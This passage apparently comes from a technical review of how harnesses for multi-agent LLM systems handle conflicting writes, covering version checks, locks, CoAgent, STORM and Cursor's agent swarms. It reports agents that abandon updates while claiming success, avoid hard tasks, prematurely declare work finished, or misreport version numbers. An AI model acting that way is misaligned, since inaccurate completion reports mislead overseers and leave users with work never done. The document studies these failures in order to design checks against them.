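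The database has to compare the version and write the data in a single step. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 kinds of operation on a PostgreSQL database, with other changes timed to interfere. When the harness checked first and wrote in a separate step, 45.5% of the writes were unsafe, the same share as with no check.

The harness should also supply the version number from its own record, because a number the model writes into its request is a self-report. Zheng and colleagues replayed 3,456 requests from three small models. Of these, 4.9% led to unsafe writes when the database relied on the model's number, and none did when it used the number the harness had stored. In 43.7% of its requests, one of the models, Phi-4-mini, gave a different number from the one it had been shown. Sometimes that number matched the data's current version because another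 change had just been made, so the check passed. The other two models copied the number much more reliably, and larger models probably would too, but the harness already has the number and doesn't need it from the model.

Version checks also reject harmless changes. If a colleague corrects one customer's phone number, the table's version goes up, and the database refuses an import that would have been fine. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, the version check blocked the 80% of harmless changes that touched the same row. The alternative is to check the condition that matters, such as whether the 400 customers are still missing. Condition checks blocked none of the harmless changes and allowed no unsafe writes in the situations they were written for. But they missed all five hazards they weren't written for, such as deleting a file that another job had just started to use. The version check caught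 three of those five.

### What agents do when a write fails

Rejecting a write protects the data, but the update still has to be made. Escriva, in *Agent Swarms are a Distributed Systems Problem*, describes agents that maintain a wiki at Chroma, a database company. An early version used Git to handle conflicts. In three-eighths of the calls that Escriva examined, the agent gave up after repeated conflicts, and in half it gave up because what it had read was out of date. Skipping the write was right only in the remaining eighth. One agent wrote, "Rather than fight the merge, let me just skip the root page update." If the harness then accepts the agent's claim that it is done, it records a success for an update that was never made.

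What the harness tells an agent after blocking a request greatly affects whether the agent tries again. Zheng and colleagues blocked requests that had become unsafe and recorded how often the models retried them. The models retried in 48.2% of cases when they were told only that the version had changed and were given an out-of-date copy of the data, but in 1.6% when they were told which condition had failed and what the current value was.

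Chroma now gives an agent an exclusive lock on a page when the agent first reads it. If an older job needs the page, the younger job holding the lock has to release it and start again, but its finished edits stay in the wiki. This works for a wiki because each edit is useful without the others. It would work poorly for an import followed by a report, where partly finished work can mislead people.

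### Cursor's experience

Cursor, which makes a coding tool, ran hundreds of agents for about a week to build a web browser. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes how the design changed. At first all the agents were equals and coordinated through a shared file, where each one looked at what the others were doing, claimed a task and updated its status. A lock stopped two agents from claiming the same task.

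Agents held the lock on the shared file too long or forgot to release it. Some failed while holding it, some tried to take a lock they already had, and some changed the file without taking the lock. Even when the lock worked, 20 agents slowed to the throughput of two or three. In a longer account, *Towards self-driving codebases*, Lin puts the figure at one to three and adds that more prompting didn't help.

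One lock can have this effect. Suppose a task takes 10 minutes and the agent holds the lock for 4 of them. At most 15 tasks an hour can use the lock, which is what two and a half agents would complete if they never had to wait. Adding agents beyond that only makes the queue longer.

Many of these faults arose because the models operated the lock themselves. A harness could take the lock, update the file and release the lock in its own code within milliseconds, and a lease would free a lock held by an agent that crashed. Cursor's experience is therefore stronger evidence against locks that models control than against locks in general.

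Cursor next tried optimistic concurrency control, under which a write failed if the file had changed since the agent read it. This was simpler and more robust, but the agents still coordinated poorly. They avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes, and none took responsibility for the project as a whole.

Dividing the agents into roles worked better, though it took several attempts. In one version, a planner wrote the plan, an executor assigned tasks, and a judge decided whether to run another round. The slowest worker held up each round. A later version gave nearly all the coordinating jobs to the executor, which sometimes stopped working or prematurely declared the project finished.

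In the final design, a main planner divides the project and can appoint further planners for parts of it. Each worker does one task in its own copy of the code and doesn't communicate with other workers. When a worker finishes, the harness sends its written handoff to the planner that requested the task. The handoff is a self-report, but the planner also gets the latest code and can check the handoff against it.

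This system reached about 1,000 commits (saved sets of changes) an hour. Cursor accepted a small, steady rate of errors because requiring every commit to be perfect had led many agents to work on the same fault at once. Lin suggests a final clean-up before release, which is reasonable for code nobody is using yet but not for irreversible actions.

In *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, Lin reports that workers still handled conflicts badly, usually overwriting the other agent's change or abandoning their own. Cursor now has a neutral agent merge the changes. Cursor also compared its old and new harnesses by having each rebuild the SQLite database from its manual. With Grok 4.5, the old harness produced more than 70,000 merge conflicts in about two hours before Cursor paused it, while the new one produced fewer than 1,000 in four hours.

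These are Cursor's observations of its own system, and it didn't publish a controlled comparison of locks, optimistic control and planners on the same task. The SQLite test used the same models and time limit for both harnesses, but the new harness differed in its planning, merging, reviews and version-control software, so we can't tell from the test which change reduced the conflicts.

### How CoAgent repairs conflicts

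CoAgent, which Lyu and colleagues introduced in June 2026, tries to avoid both long waits and complete restarts. They illustrate the problem with two agents on a live cluster of computers. A has to find and repair every service that runs a faulty version of its software. B has to prepare a test copy of one service, `geo`, that will later receive some of its users:

1. A lists the services and finds three with the faulty version, including `geo`.
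2. B looks up which version `geo` runs and creates a test copy with the same one.
3. A repairs the three services on its list. The test copy isn't on the list because it didn't exist in step 1.

Both agents report success, but the test copy still runs the faulty version. Having the agents work one at a time, in either order, would have prevented this. Giving each agent separate things to edit wouldn't have helped, because they never edited the same thing.

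CoAgent handles such cases as follows:

1. Before the agents start, the harness puts them in a fixed order, say A before B. The result should be the same as if A had finished before B began.
2. When an agent reads something, the harness includes changes by agents earlier in the order and leaves out changes by later ones.
3. Changes normally take effect at once.
4. If A changes something that B has already read, the harness sends B a notice with the new value. B's model decides whether this affects its work and repairs only the affected part.
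5. If B has already changed something that A then changes, the harness makes the result match the fixed order, if necessary by undoing B's change first.

Without a fixed order among agents, two of them could keep responding to each other's notices forever. Suppose one agent must set *x* to half of *y*, and another must set *y* to half of *x*. If each responds to the other's changes, neither finishes. CoAgent prevents this loop by sending notices only from earlier agents to later ones.

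The undo operations come from *sagas*, a database method that divides a long job into steps and pairs each step with an action that compensates for it. In CoAgent, whoever builds a tool must register its undo operation in advance, and before the tool acts, it saves whatever the undo will need. A tool that deletes 50 customer rows, for example, would save them first. Like Atomix, CoAgent holds back irreversible actions. It waits until every earlier agent has finished before running them.

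In the import example, the import agent would come first and the report agent second. If the report agent averaged 600 rows and the other 400 arrived later, it would get a notice and could recalculate. It couldn't publish the report until the import agent had finished. But if the import agent stopped at 600 rows and wrongly declared its work complete, the harness would let the report agent publish.

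### What the CoAgent experiments found

Lyu and colleagues used ten pairs of tasks, half from a simulated office and half from a live cluster. They designed the second task in each pair to conflict with the first. DeepSeek-V4-Flash ran each pair ten times with each method, and a run counted as correct if its result matched either order of working one at a time. The speeds and token costs in the table are relative to running the agents one at a time:

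| Method | Speed | Token cost | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coordination | About 1.5× | About the same | Only 13% of runs were correct |
| Two-phase locking | 1.04× | Substantially higher | 0.81 deadlocks per run |
| Optimistic control with full restarts | 0.93× | 1.83× | 0.95 restarts per run |
| CoAgent | 1.4× | 1.15× | An agent misjudged a notice in 5 of 100 runs |

The faulty-version example took 50.2 seconds with one agent at a time, 53.1 with locks, 63.7 with optimistic control and 32.8 with CoAgent. With CoAgent, agent B received a notice after 15.7 seconds, checked `geo` again and corrected its test copy with one command. With optimistic control, B had to discard about 32 seconds of work and start again.

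Every pair in the experiments contained a conflict, which is the worst case for locks and restarts. If agents rarely touched the same things, they would rarely have to wait or restart, and CoAgent's advantage would shrink. The experiments also used only two agents at a time, so they don't show how well the method works with hundreds.

### Does CoAgent bring back trust in self-reports?

CoAgent relies partly on the agents' own judgment. Lyu and colleagues prove that its runs are serializable, but the proof assumes that an agent correctly recognises which notices matter and repairs everything that depended on the old value. The harness doesn't check either assumption, so if an agent decides that a notice is irrelevant, the harness continues as if that agent's work were sound.

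This is a narrower kind of trust than accepting "the import is finished". The harness supplies the new value and records who received each notice, so a person can later trace a bad decision. But mistakes accumulate here too. If each important notice had an independent 5% chance of being misjudged, a run with 20 of them would have a 64% chance of at least one mistake.

A completion gate would reduce the risk. The harness could check that the test copy is on the repaired version before sending users to it. Lyu and colleagues used hand-written conditions like this one to score their runs.

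CoAgent also relies on each tool's declaration of what it reads and changes. If a declaration leaves something out, the harness won't send a notice about it. When no suitable tool exists, a second model writes one, so the declaration can be another unchecked statement by a model. In a test on 71 cluster tasks, that model built 25 tools, and an agent using them completed 63 tasks, compared with 45 for an agent with an ordinary command line. The test shows that a model can build useful tools, but it didn't involve agents competing over the same data.

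### Separate copies, merged later

Many coding harnesses avoid interference by giving each agent its own copy of the project and merging the copies afterwards, which is when conflicts appear. *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (2026) replayed merges for 747 pairs of proposed changes by coding agents. Git found overlapping edits in 19.8% of pairs from the same kind of agent and 41.7% of pairs from different kinds.

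Git compares lines of text, and A changed only `main.py` while B changed only `utils.py`, so Git would merge the renamed function without reporting a conflict. Someone has to run the merged program to discover the broken call. Live databases and clusters are harder to handle because a harness often can't copy and merge them.

STORM, which Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management*, describe, keeps all the agents in one folder and applies a version check to every file an agent has read. It would reject A's `main.py` because `utils.py` had changed, then show A which file was out of date. Liu and colleagues compared it with separate copies, using Claude Sonnet 4.6. *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents* (Geng and Neubig, 2026) had earlier tested separate copies on the same two benchmarks. Commit0-Lite asks agents to fill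 in missing code in 16 software libraries, and PaperBench asks them to reproduce research papers. Higher scores are better:

| Method | Commit0-Lite, Geng and Neubig | Commit0-Lite, Liu and colleagues | PaperBench, Geng and Neubig | PaperBench, Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 53.1 | 66.4 | 57.2 | 68.7 |
| Shared folder, with instructions to keep apart | 56.1 | 65.4 | 55.5 | Not tested |
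| Separate copies | 59.1 | 63.8 | 63.3 | 72.7 |
| STORM | Not tested | 82.5 | Not tested | 74.1 |

The two studies have different results on whether separate copies beat a single agent on Commit0-Lite. With Sonnet, STORM did best, but with Qwen 3.6 Plus and DeepSeek V4 Pro, a single agent had a higher average score on that benchmark. STORM's agents also see one another's latest code and leave comments explaining their edits, so the version check may account for only part of the gain.

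### Marking old copies as invalid

Multicore processors have a similar problem, because each core keeps its own copies of data from shared memory. When one core changes a value, the hardware marks the other copies as invalid, and a core fetches the new value only when it needs it. *Token Coherence* (Parakhin, 2026) applies this method to documents that agents share, mainly to save tokens, since some harnesses resend every shared document to every agent at each step.

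In simulations, the method used 84% to 95% fewer tokens than resending everything. The simulations involved no language models, and Parakhin assumed the access patterns, so real savings could be quite different.

The method stops two agents from changing the same document at once, but it treats each document separately, so it would mark A's copy of `utils.py` as invalid and still let A save `main.py`. Its write locks expire after 30 seconds by default. In Parakhin's tests on slow servers, this expiry cancelled valid changes before the model had finished writing them.

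### Are most coordination failures really concurrency failures?

Yang and colleagues argue that many failures blamed on poor communication or coordination are concurrency failures, and that builders should prioritize concurrency control. Their examples show convincingly that such failures can occur, but their evidence for how common these failures are is weaker, because much of it comes from reinterpreting categories from other studies.

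For instance, they cite a benchmark in which agents submitted answers too early in 37.2% of failures, which they attribute to missing synchronisation. But an agent can also submit early because it wrongly believes it has finished, as agents working alone do. They also attribute "inter-agent misalignment", a category from another study, to stale reads and inconsistent state. According to Parakhin, that category includes agents that withhold information or lose part of their conversation history. Both can happen when agents take turns.

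Some of their other evidence doesn't address whether parallel work causes errors. One system took 800 seconds with parallel scheduling and 4,505 seconds without it, which shows only that parallel work is faster. They also cite the gain of nearly eight points that Geng and Neubig found on PaperBench from using separate copies, but leave out the three-point gain on Commit0-Lite.

A better test would run the same agents on the same tasks, together and one at a time. Failures that disappear when the agents take turns are concurrency failures. CoAgent's experiments come close, but Lyu and colleagues chose tasks that were bound to conflict, so their results can't show how often conflicts arise in ordinary work. Cursor's experience suggests that other problems matter too, since its agents still avoided hard tasks after Cursor replaced the locks with optimistic concurrency control.

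Yang and colleagues limit their claim to agents that share changing data, and they acknowledge that they didn't measure the trade-offs they discuss. A version check is worth adding even if these failures are rare, because a single lost update can waste several minutes of an agent's work. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, a typical check using the harness's own version number took 0.1 milliseconds.
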